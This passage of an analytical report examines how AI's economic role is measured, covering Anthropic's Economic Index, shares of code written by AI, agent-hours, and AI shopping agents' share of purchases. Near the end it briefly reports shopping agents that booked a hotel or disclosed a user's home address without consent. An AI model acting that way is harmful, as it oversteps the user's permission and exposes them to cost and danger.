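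Falling concentration is equally ambiguous as evidence of growing breadth. The top ten tasks' share of chat fell from 24% to 19%, but almost all of the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples, and the change was mostly in the mix of users and purposes. Coding moved to the API, new users asked about sports and home maintenance, and coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Seasonal changes like this can skew a one-week sample. Anthropic now samples continuously, and it found that tax questions in the US were about eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

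A third series tracks the share of occupations in which people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. It rose from 36% in Anthropic's earlier work to 49% in the January 2026 edition and barely changed in March. This is the closest the Index comes to measuring breadth, but the count is cumulative across editions, so it can't fall when people stop using Claude for a task because it didn't help. It also records only that a task has appeared in the data.

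### Did Claude do the work well?

The January edition added five measures, which Anthropic calls "economic primitives". Claude estimates all of them from the transcripts.

| Measure | What Claude estimates | Chat, November 2025 | API, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Time a person would need alone and with AI, and whether the conversation contains several tasks | 3.1 hours alone, 15 minutes with AI | 1.7 hours alone, 5 minutes with AI |
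| Skill | Schooling needed to understand the prompt and the reply, and whether the user could have managed alone | 12.2 years for the prompt | – |
| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal | 46% work | 74% work |
| Autonomy | How far the user leaves decisions to Claude, from 1 to 5 | about 3.5 | lower |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% | 49% |

Autonomy is a useful additional measure because automation does not capture it. For example, translating a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide.

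Success is the most important measure for aggregate competence, but it is also the hardest to trust, because the model that did the work, or a closely related one, grades it from the transcript alone. A grader reading the transcript in which the wholesaler's coding system changed the stock record would very likely have recorded a success, because it could not have seen the empty shelves. Anthropic compared its chat classifiers with a human researcher's judgements on a small set of transcripts that users had shared when they gave feedback. For API traffic, it used internal and synthetic data. It claims only that the measures are "directionally accurate", which is reasonable for comparing easy tasks with hard ones but is weak support for saying that Claude succeeds 67% of the time rather than 55% or 75%.

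Claude's grades at least vary plausibly between tasks. It judged 78% of conversations about managing everyday life successful, compared with 61% for software development. Anthropic also published a success rate of 49% for its business customers, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to flatter its product.

The 49% figure describes individual API records, so it does not mean that half of all business software built on Claude fails. A record may come from the middle of a job, and the customer's software may check the reply, try again or pass it to a person. Conversely, 20 good replies may add up to a bad result. Because the records aren't linked, the Index can't be used to measure how well Claude performs across a series of requests, let alone how well it works with another company's system.

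The success rate also depends on the user, so it measures a person and a model together. Conversations by people with at least six months' experience succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than those by newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after also controlling for model, country and purpose. Experienced users may have learned to use Claude better, or people who had poor results may have stopped using it.

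### Effective AI coverage

With success rates and data on working time, Anthropic could improve on a count of tasks. It defines effective AI coverage as the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully:

effective coverage = Σ (task's share of working time × Claude's success rate on the task)

Tasks that do not appear in the data add nothing to effective coverage. For example, an office assistant might have four tasks, which fill 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the day. If Claude appears in the first task, with a 70% success rate, and in the third, with a 50% success rate, task coverage is 2/4, or 50%, and effective coverage is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.47. If Claude appeared only in the two smallest tasks, with the same success rates, task coverage would still be 50%, but effective coverage would be 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.12.

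The correction changes coverage considerably for some occupations. Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but their effective coverage is among the highest because one of those tasks, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of their time and Claude usually succeeds at it. The correction lowers coverage for microbiologists because Claude covers half of their tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

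Effective coverage combines breadth with reliability, so it comes closer to measuring competence than either the automation share or observed exposure. But it depends heavily on how well conversations match jobs. A task counts once it passes the privacy threshold of 15 conversations in a million, and it is then weighted by its full share of the working day. Radiologists score highly because they spend most of their day interpreting images and writing reports on them, and Claude has high success rates on both tasks. Patients and students could produce many of those conversations. Anthropic raises a similar problem with teachers, since a conversation that matches "giving a lecture" may not reduce the time they spend lecturing.

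### Why is the task length 3.5 hours in one place and 19 in another?

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. In the API data, the rate drops from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for those that would take five hours or more. A straight line fitted to the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, the rate falls more slowly, and the line reaches 50% only when Anthropic extends it beyond the data, to about 19 hours.

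Part of the difference arises because a chat user can correct Claude. The user can notice that Claude has misread the question, say so, and break the rest of the job into smaller pieces. An API record has one request and one reply, so that help is missing. The 19 hours therefore measure what people can get done with Claude while they supervise it, and provide very little evidence of how it operates without human input.

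Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. Suppose Claude could complete 30 out of 100 five-hour jobs. Users have some idea which ones it can complete, so they bring 50, including 27 of the 30. The observed success rate is 54%, although the rate for all 100 jobs is 30%. API customers look for tasks that run well without supervision, while chat users look for tasks that benefit from discussion. METR avoids this problem by measuring time horizons on a fixed set of tasks.

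The selection of users and tasks makes trends in the success rate even harder to interpret than its level. If next year's model is much better, people may bring it harder versions of the same tasks, and the success rate could stay where it was even though aggregate competence had grown. A wave of new users with easy questions, on the other hand, would raise the rate without any improvement in the model.

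### From time saved to productivity

Anthropic has also used these records to estimate how much widespread use of AI could add to US labour productivity. The basic calculation multiplies each task's share of wages by the logarithm of the speed-up, and then adds up the results:

gain = Σ *s* × ln(time alone ÷ time with AI)

A task that accounts for 1% of wages and goes ten times faster contributes 0.01 × ln(10), or about 2.3%. Spread over ten years, and including the extra investment that higher productivity would attract, the total across tasks is 1.8 percentage points of additional growth a year.

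This calculation treats every attempt as a success. If Claude succeeds at the task only 60% of the time, Anthropic multiplies the contribution by 0.6, which leaves about 1.4%. It also assumes that workers can shift their effort towards tasks that have become faster, but a teacher who plans lessons in a tenth of the time still has to teach the class.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose a teacher spends half her time planning and half in class, and planning becomes ten times faster while classwork does not change. At σ = 1, the basic case, she becomes 3.2 times as productive. At σ = 0.5, where the tasks depend on each other more, she becomes 1.8 times as productive, the same as if she did her old work in 55% of the time. At σ = 1.5, the gain is 3.9 times. The table gives Anthropic's results for the whole economy in percentage points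 of annual growth.

| Assumptions | From chat data | From API data |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings only | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for success | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Adjusted for success and bottlenecks (σ = 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Bottlenecks alone lower the estimate to 0.7–0.9, and at σ = 1.5 it rises to 2.2–2.6 before any adjustment for success. Nobody has measured σ for this purpose in the Index, so the last row illustrates how much bottlenecks could matter rather than giving a best estimate.

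The cut-off for rare tasks is a bigger concern, because it changes the result by more than success rates and bottlenecks combined. The calculation includes only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample, a threshold Anthropic chose because it reproduces an earlier estimate from a smaller sample. According to a footnote, including every task with 15 or more conversations gives a result of about 5 points a year. The data also predate Claude Opus 4.5, so even a perfect calculation would describe models that Anthropic has since replaced.

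The size of the corrections is more informative about aggregate competence than the final number. Accounting for imperfect reliability lowers the estimated gain by a third or more, and accounting for unchanged parts of the job can lower what is left by roughly another third. Scoring Claude on separate tasks would not reveal the second reduction.

### Asking the users

Conversations with AI don't show the tasks that people never bring to it. In April 2026, Anthropic started a survey to ask about those tasks, among other things, and linked the answers to respondents' usage in May and June. About 9,700 respondents remained after it excluded people with fewer than five sessions. Anthropic asked them what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today. This is very close to the capability we want to measure, including capability that nobody is using, and respondents know their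 own jobs.

Respondents reported that AI could do a larger share of their tasks than observed exposure suggests for their occupations, but a smaller share than the theoretical ratings suggest. Nearly six in ten expected the share to be in a higher band within a year, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

The respondents differed from typical US workers. About 30% were in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of US workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7% nationally. Only 12% were women. The survey went to a random sample of Claude users, but some were presumably more willing to answer than others. People who find AI useless for their job would rarely be in the sample.

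Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI can do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and awareness of context. If experienced workers are better at judging what AI can do, the average answer is too high. But they may have different tasks from beginners in the same occupation. People who delegate more to AI also report that it can do more, either because they have learned what works by delegating or because they already believed it.

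The forecasts look less informative. Respondents expected about the same increase regardless of their occupation's exposure, their country's income or their experience. Anthropic suggests this is consistent with a "rising tide" of broad improvement. The same pattern would also appear if people had a general impression that AI was getting better and added it to their view of AI today.

Ten percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, which is slightly below the usual annual rate of job loss in the US. They worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. That seems far too high given the payroll and unemployment data. Heavy users of AI are evidently not reliable forecasters of employment, and there is little reason to trust their forecasts of AI capabilities without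 further evidence.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

A weakness of the Index is that it covers only one company's customers. If a software firm switches from Claude to a competitor, coding will fall as a share of Claude's traffic even though AI is doing as much coding as before. Other companies' records could help, but those companies categorize conversations differently.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated on 26 October 2026, draws on ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. OpenAI says that its classifiers work on messages without personal details and that its researchers do not read the raw text. The classifiers sort messages into asking (seeking information), doing (requesting an output or a completed task) and expressing (sharing views or feelings). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to use ChatGPT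 for doing.

Work use of ChatGPT seems to be mostly about getting things done, which OpenAI calls "doing", but this category differs from Anthropic's "automation". If a user asks for a draft and then spends an hour improving it with ChatGPT, OpenAI counts that as doing, while Anthropic would probably call it augmentation. Doing also describes what the user wants, regardless of the quality of the result. OpenAI's data leave out business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, which is probably where most of the delegation happens.

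OpenAI studies business customers separately and has reported a widening gap between the heaviest users and typical firms. In August 2026, it found that the tenth of firms with the heaviest use generated 8.3 times as many output tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce) per active user as typical firms did. In May, it had put the gap at 3.5 times as much "intelligence per worker". Because the measures differ, these figures don't show that the gap more than doubled in three months. Tokens are also a poor proxy for accomplishment, because an agent that repeats steps without making progress produces a lot of them. In Anthropic's June data, token use tends to rise with the wage for the work, but pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those of statistical assistants, who earn about a third as much as pharmacists.

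OpenAI has one advantage in matching conversations to jobs, which is that it can start from the user's occupation. Its July 2026 study took users in eight occupational groups, such as finance and marketing, and checked whether their work messages matched the activities that O\*NET lists for their own occupation. A marketer who builds a financial model then counts as a marketer working outside her usual role. Anthropic's task data would assign the same conversation to a financial occupation, without recording that the user was a marketer.

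*Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study, matches each conversation to O\*NET activities twice, once for what the user is trying to achieve and once for what the AI does. If someone wants to repair a printer and the AI explains how, the user's goal is repair but the AI's action is closer to teaching. With a single label per conversation, this could be wrongly counted as AI repairing printers. The study also measures success using both user feedback and a classifier, and rates how much of each activity the AI can handle. Users who give feedback may not be typical, but they know whether the AI's help solved their problem.

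Even if all three companies used the same labels and pooled their records, they could still calculate only each task's share of AI conversations. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude chats in November 2025, but we can't infer from this whether AI did 5% or 50% of the world's programming, because the records exclude work people did without AI.

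## How much code and office work is done by AI?

A company that writes software records every change to its code, including changes people make without AI, so it can calculate the share of its code that AI writes. This share can't be calculated from AI sellers' usage records. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than 25% of the company's new code, and Google later reported 50% and then 75%. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

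### What counts as written by AI?

A line of AI code goes through several stages before anyone uses it. The AI suggests the line to a developer, who accepts or rejects it. If the developer accepts it, they then commit it, which saves it in the project's history, and usually put it into a pull request, a proposal to add changes to the shared code. If the team approves the pull request, someone merges the changes into the shared code.

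AI's share of code depends on the stage at which a company counts the lines. Suppose that in one week AI suggests 1,000 lines and a developer types 200. The developer accepts 400 of the suggested lines, commits 300 of those and merges 200, while keeping all 200 typed lines throughout. AI's share is 83% of all lines suggested or typed, 67% after acceptance, 60% after the commit and 50% after the merge. Google's figure covers code that AI generates and engineers then approve, so it belongs near the end of this process, as does Anthropic's.

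AI's measured share also depends on the unit counted. If an AI writes 10 of the 60 lines in a pull request and someone labels the whole request as AI-authored, AI's share is 100% by pull requests and 17% by lines.

An AI can write code without deciding what the code should do. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Someone who looked only at the finished code would credit Claude with nearly all of the work.

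### Counts from outside the AI companies

Independent researchers mostly work with public code on GitHub, where developers store and share their projects. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise AI-written Python functions. They applied it to more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers and estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US. The study first appeared in June 2025, so its data are older than the models behind the 75% and 80% figures.

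*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a newer, lower count. It covers the public projects of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traceable use of AI to write code. The true share is probably much higher, because developers can paste code from a chat window without leaving a trace. The same methods detected no AI use in the first quarter of 2024, when AI autocomplete was already common, which suggests that they produce few false alarms but miss a great deal.

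*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses private records from a mid-sized software company that had encouraged its staff to use AI. By April 2026, the company was labeling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

| Source | AI's share | What counts as AI's | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 75% | Code that AI generates and engineers approve | New code at Google |
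| Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged code that AI wrote | Merged code at Anthropic |
| He and colleagues | About 90% | Pull requests with the company's AI label | Pull requests at one company, without those from bots |
| Daniotti and colleagues | 29% | Functions that a classifier attributes to AI | Python functions by US developers on GitHub |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | 17% | Pull requests with traceable AI use | Merged pull requests in public projects of 224 organisations |

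The companies at the top of the table adopted AI early and enthusiastically, which explains some of the spread, but differences in date, unit and detection method could easily explain as much.

### A share of a growing total

Even a perfect count of the code AI writes wouldn't show how much human work it had replaced. Suppose programmers at one firm write 100 units of code a month, and continue to do so after AI starts adding 400. AI's share is 400/500, or 80%, though it has replaced none of their work. At another firm, programmers used to write 500 units a month, and now they write 100 while AI writes 400. AI's share is also 80%, but it has replaced four fifths of what the programmers used to write.

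Anthropic's figures look more like those of the first firm. According to Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did two years ago. If AI writes 80% of that code, people write 1.6 times as much as they shipped before. A coder quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) claimed that Anthropic was creating 20 times as much code as a few months earlier, with Claude writing 95% of it. On those numbers, the remaining 5% equals the company's entire previous output.

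The share also becomes less sensitive to AI's output as it rises. If people keep writing 100 units, AI's output has to more than double, from 400 units to 900, to raise its share from 80% to 90%.

Some of the additional code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, who said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average. They estimated that 27% of this Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude, such as building dashboards that were nice to have but not worth a person's time. If we exclude this extra work, they used Claude in about 51% of the rest. More than half of the respondents also said that they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. These are opinions about models that Anthropic has since replaced, but they illustrate that AI can be used in far more work than it can do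 alone.

### Does more code lead to more software?

A study by He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

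Since 90% of pull requests had the label by the end, developers were making only about four unlabelled ones a month, compared with about 21 before, when few had the label. AI had replaced most of the old way of writing code and also added to the total. But output would have risen tenfold if developers had kept up their earlier work without AI and AI had added enough to make up 90% of the total.

To estimate how much of the doubling AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. About 12% came as an immediate jump, and the rest built up as people used the tools more. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither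 of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, even though a target based on pull requests gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although people reviewed a smaller fraction of the code. However, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. A rising AI share of the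 work therefore doesn't show that AI costs less than human workers.

He and colleagues could not measure what the added code accomplished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) came closer in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* by also measuring software releases and app usage. They matched records of AI use to the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers and compared adopters with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents. Releases, the versions that a project publishes for people to use, rose by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

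They attribute the gap to the human parts of the process, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, even lower than the 0.5 in Anthropic's bottleneck calculation. Suppose that coding and the remaining human work count equally towards a release. If coding rises to 2.8 times its old level and the human work stays the same, an elasticity of 0.25 implies 24% more releases. Unlimited code would raise this only to 26%.

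The 30% figure for releases is more informative about aggregate competence than the 180% figure, because a release requires people and AI systems to finish something together. Flat usage is harder to interpret. People have limited time for apps, so a good new app may take its users from another, leaving total usage unchanged however well AI wrote the software.

### Agent-hours at Anthropic

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied office work as well as code in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic, Wilmers is a professor at MIT, and Catipon works for the software firm Atlassian. The team used employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, surveys, internal messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and interviews with 17 employees.

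The study's best-known result compares the hours worked by AI agents with the hours worked by employees. It separates interactive agents, which an employee directs, from autonomous agents, which run without that direction. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the two kinds together worked more hours than employees for the first time in March 2026. By August, interactive agents alone worked six hours for every employee hour. Because the August ratio excludes autonomous agents, it can't be compared directly with the March result, and the ratio for all agents must have been higher. In Anthropic's research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

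Six agent-hours may represent much more or much less work than six human hours. The same report adds ten minutes to the count if a fast agent writes it and three hours if a slow one does. If Anthropic made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same work, agent-hours would fall by half. Agent-hours are therefore a poor measure of competence on their own, because they can fall when AI improves.

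The ratio is even harder to interpret because interactive agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the six agent hours per employee hour include this waiting, the agents were active for only 1.2 of them. If the six hours exclude it, the agents spent another 24 hours waiting.

### Output per employee

Financial Express lists how output changed between December 2025 and May 2026:

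| Measure | May 2026 relative to December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Code commits per engineer | 5.1 times |
| Data queries per data scientist | 3.1 times |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1 times |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7 times |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 times |
| Invoices processed per accounts payable employee | 1.4 times |

Deals and hires may have risen less than commits and queries because they need a customer or candidate to agree. Commits and queries are steps towards a result, and an engineer can produce them without anyone else's agreement. The increases could also have causes other than AI. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and a company growing that fast has more suppliers to pay and more contracts to sign. If its invoices increase faster than its number of clerks, each clerk handles more invoices even without AI.

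Wilmers and colleagues have better evidence for engineers. They followed 192 who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not over the same period. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, the analysis controlled for lasting differences between individuals and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Commits rose quickly after adoption. To check quality, the researchers compared agent-written code with code the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and directory. They found no statistically significant difference in how much of each the company deleted or reversed within 90 days.

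This comparison rules out company growth as an explanation for the engineers' gains, provided that growth affected both groups equally. It can't rule out that engineers adopted agents just as they started projects that needed a lot of code. Passing the 90-day check is a fairly good sign of reliability because the code is in real use, but bad code can survive 90 days if nobody has a reason to look at it.

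Hiring is further evidence, because managers bear the consequences of hiring fewer people. Anthropic surveyed its managers in April, and about one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to hire fewer people. The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%.

### Human attention as the bottleneck

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports their estimate of how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. The estimate is 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

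Employees respond by doing what the study calls meta-work, such as writing instructions for groups of agents, building tools to monitor them, and having one agent check another. Meta-work's share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

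The fifth ability that slow failure may require is continuing without human input, and the waiting time shows that these interactive agents often can't do this or aren't allowed to. But the 80% figure overstates the problem if employees leave sessions open over lunch, or start more agents than they can attend to because an idle agent costs little. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

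One of the interviews is more informative about coordination. In it, an engineer compared the agents to children who demand help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein interprets this as the agents failing to model what the engineer is doing and when an interruption is worthwhile. Such a failure would not show up in counts of commits or agent-hours, except perhaps as more activity.

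### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, which is level AL4 on Anthropic's scale.

The index measures who runs the work, so it reflects the fifth ability more closely than the share of code written by AI does. However, Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, which raises the same difficulty as Claude grading its own conversations in the Economic Index.

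A cut-off at one level can also make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. If a quarter of the company's research projects were just below AL4 in February, and researchers then handed over one more decision to AI in each, the index would rise by 25 points even though the way people worked had changed only slightly. If the ratings are accurate, the rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore strong evidence that AI is doing more of the research, but much weaker evidence of how much more.

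### Would other firms see the same?

If Anthropic, a company with thousands of employees, has AI write most of its code and does not have to undo that code more often, then current AI systems can do this under favourable conditions. One honestly reported case is enough to show that, and outside researchers would have had trouble finding it without the company's internal data.

The reports are much weaker evidence of how much work AI does at other firms or how soon those firms will follow. Anthropic's staff can use new models before customers can, and many of them build the tools they use. One employee described pressure to "use Claude for everything", so heavy use may partly reflect the company's culture. Anthropic also sells Claude and is preparing to go public, which gives it a reason to choose measures that make Claude look productive. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic.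 Its Report Explains Why* reports the study's caution that much of what Anthropic does can't be replicated across the economy.

The company that He and colleagues studied does not develop frontier models, but they regard its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average because it paid for AI tools without limiting their use. Adopting AI raised developers' output there by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has almost no code from before 2022, while a bank or an airline may depend on code that is decades old.

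## How many purchases, trades and decisions do AI systems make?

Purchases by AI agents test whether a second party will accept the result, which AI's share of code barely measures. An agent that buys a coat must find one, choose it, get through the shop's checkout and make a payment that a bank will honour. If agents made a large share of the world's purchases, that would be good evidence that AI systems can coordinate with people and firms outside the company that deployed them. In the many figures from the 2026 holiday season, AI's share ranges from 0.05% to 21%.

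### Completed, recommended and influenced purchases

Most of that range arises because "AI purchase" can mean three things. If a shopper's agent compares suitcases, picks one and pays, the agent has completed the purchase. If a chatbot suggests a suitcase and the shopper follows the link and pays for it herself, AI has recommended the purchase. If she goes straight to the shop's website and buys a suitcase shown beside suggestions that software chose for her, AI may have influenced the purchase, even though she didn't ask for its help.

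The 21% is a projection by Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, of the share of online spending that AI would influence. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports that Salesforce expected AI to influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion that people would spend online worldwide from 24 to 30 November. A year earlier, Salesforce's *AI and Agents Propel Cyber Week to Record $336.6B in Global Spend* (2025) said this influence works through "personalized product recommendations and conversational customer service". Online shops had recommendation software long before they had chatbots, so some of the 21% may come from older kinds of software.

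Salesforce also estimates these sales rather than simply counting them. The method note to its *Amid Record-Breaking Cyber Week, AI Agents Expected to Influence $73B in Sales* (2025) describes a blend of its own data, other companies' data and "several market assumptions". Salesforce later put the 2025 figure at $67 billion, somewhat below its $73 billion forecast. TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025) found little data from outside Salesforce to support even the lower number.

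Publications that repeat the figure tend to describe it in stronger terms. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) uses the headline "AI-Driven Sales", and TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026) says AI agents could account for a fifth of sales. Yet in Salesforce's own survey, only 8% of consumers had ever let AI buy something for them.

Recommended purchases are harder to count. Bain & Company, a consultancy, found that AI assistants send online shops less than 1% of their visitors, according to Inc. Russia (2026). In September, these visitors were 90% more likely than other visitors to buy something on US retail sites, according to Adobe data in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). If both findings held for the same shops, and AI sent 1% of visitors, its referrals would produce about 1.9% of orders.

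This estimate misses people who take a chatbot's advice and then buy elsewhere. PYMNTS reports that more than half of the consumers who now use AI for research they once did on Amazon still buy on Amazon. It also reports that no merchant in its study could fully connect AI visits to completed purchases. But some people who follow a chatbot's link had already decided to buy, so the chatbot may not have affected their purchase.

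### The $20 million

The most widely quoted figure for completed purchases comes from The New York Times' *Who Used A.I. Agents to Shop Over Black Friday?* (2026), which reported that agents bought about $20 million of items. According to ENTER.CO (2026), the orders went through Link, a digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion of payments of all kinds over the same days in 2025, so the agents' purchases were equal to about 0.05% of that total.

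The two numbers are hard to compare, partly because they come from different years. Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, also pointed out in iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) that Link carries only part of the agent purchases that Stripe handles. The $40 billion covers much more than holiday shopping, because businesses use Stripe for subscriptions and invoices. The agents' spending isn't all ordinary shopping either. In one week of November, over 40% of it went on flights, hotels and other travel, and only about a third on goods.

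The share stays small under other assumptions. If Stripe's payments grew by a quarter in a year, it falls to 0.04%, and if Link carried only half of the agents' spending, it doubles to 0.1%. Other sources also report very small numbers. Bain puts agents at 0.4% of online transactions worldwide. Uber took about 320 million bookings and orders in the last week of October, and agents placed about 500 of them, or one in 640,000. The research firm eMarketer forecast that agents would complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales in all of 2026, about 2% of the sales Salesforce expected AI to influence worldwide in one week.

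| What counts as AI's | AI's share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that agents paid for through Link, 2026 | 0.05% | The value of all Stripe payments in the same days of 2025 |
| Orders that agents completed (Bain) | 0.4% | Online transactions worldwide |
| Orders from shoppers whom an AI tool sent to the shop | Under 2% | Online orders, combining Bain's and Adobe's figures |
| Sales that AI influenced (Salesforce's projection) | 21% | The value of online sales worldwide in one week |

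Counting shops instead of orders makes purchases by AI agents look more common. The fraud-prevention company Accertify found that agents had placed orders at 55% of the retailers it examined but made well under 1% of purchases, according to CoinTurk. A retailer counts toward the 55% even if it received only one such order.

Two measures of agent purchases grew very quickly, but from close to nothing. Daily agent spending through Link rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November, and Forter, another fraud-prevention company, saw 115 times as many agent orders over the Thanksgiving weekend as a year before. Black Friday was a record day for agents, with 95% more spending through Link than on the previous Friday. But in Adobe's data, all US online retail spending rose from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion between the same two Fridays. Relative to that total, agent spending through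 Link therefore fell by more than 40%. People may have trusted agents more with ordinary errands than with presents, or the travel bookings in the Link data may not have followed the retail calendar.

### Sixty-eight million payments worth $3.7 million

Even among completed purchases, agents' share of transactions can differ a lot from their share of value. In Bain's data, agents made 0.4% of transactions but accounted for only 0.2% of the value, so their average order was about half the size of the overall average. Forter found the opposite, with agent orders averaging $221 against $98 for purchases people made directly. If Forter's averages applied to Bain's count, agents would account for 0.9% of the value. The two companies probably have data from different shops and kinds of agent, and nobody has reconciled their figures.

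The gap is far wider for cryptocurrency payments made by software. Many of these use x402, a protocol under which a server answers a request with a demand for payment, and the requesting software pays within milliseconds. The purchase might be a database query or a little computing time. Allium, a blockchain analytics company, counted 68.3 million agent payments in the third quarter of 2026, totalling $3.7 million. The average payment was about five cents, and the total would cover fewer than 17,000 orders of $221.

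If we combine the quarter's tiny cryptocurrency payments with the $20 million spent through Link, and assume that the Link orders also averaged $221, the cryptocurrency payments make up 99.9% of the transactions and 16% of the value. A combined count of AI agents' purchases would therefore consist almost entirely of software paying for database queries.

Other counts broadly support the finding that the payments are tiny, but the totals are less certain. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* cites a different data company, Token Terminal, which counted 66.3 million payments in 90 days, with an average payment of four cents in the busiest week. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports about 75 million x402 payments worth $24 million over 30 days in July, more than Allium found in the entire quarter. Part of the difference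 may come from who counts as an agent. PYMNTS's *Stablecoins Court CFOs as Crypto Loses Washington* describes autonomous agents as only "a sliver" of x402 activity. If so, most of the payments come from ordinary software with no AI making a choice.

### Are agents unable to buy, or not allowed to?

A share of purchases well under 1% could mean that AI agents are bad at shopping, or that shoppers, shops and banks won't let them do it.

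There is some evidence that AI agents cannot shop reliably. Visa had 22 agents shop repeatedly for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the purchases met the user's needs. Shopping for a television is easy compared with most of the tasks that slow failure would require. KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) mentions users whose agents, without their consent, booked a hotel or gave a stranger their home address.

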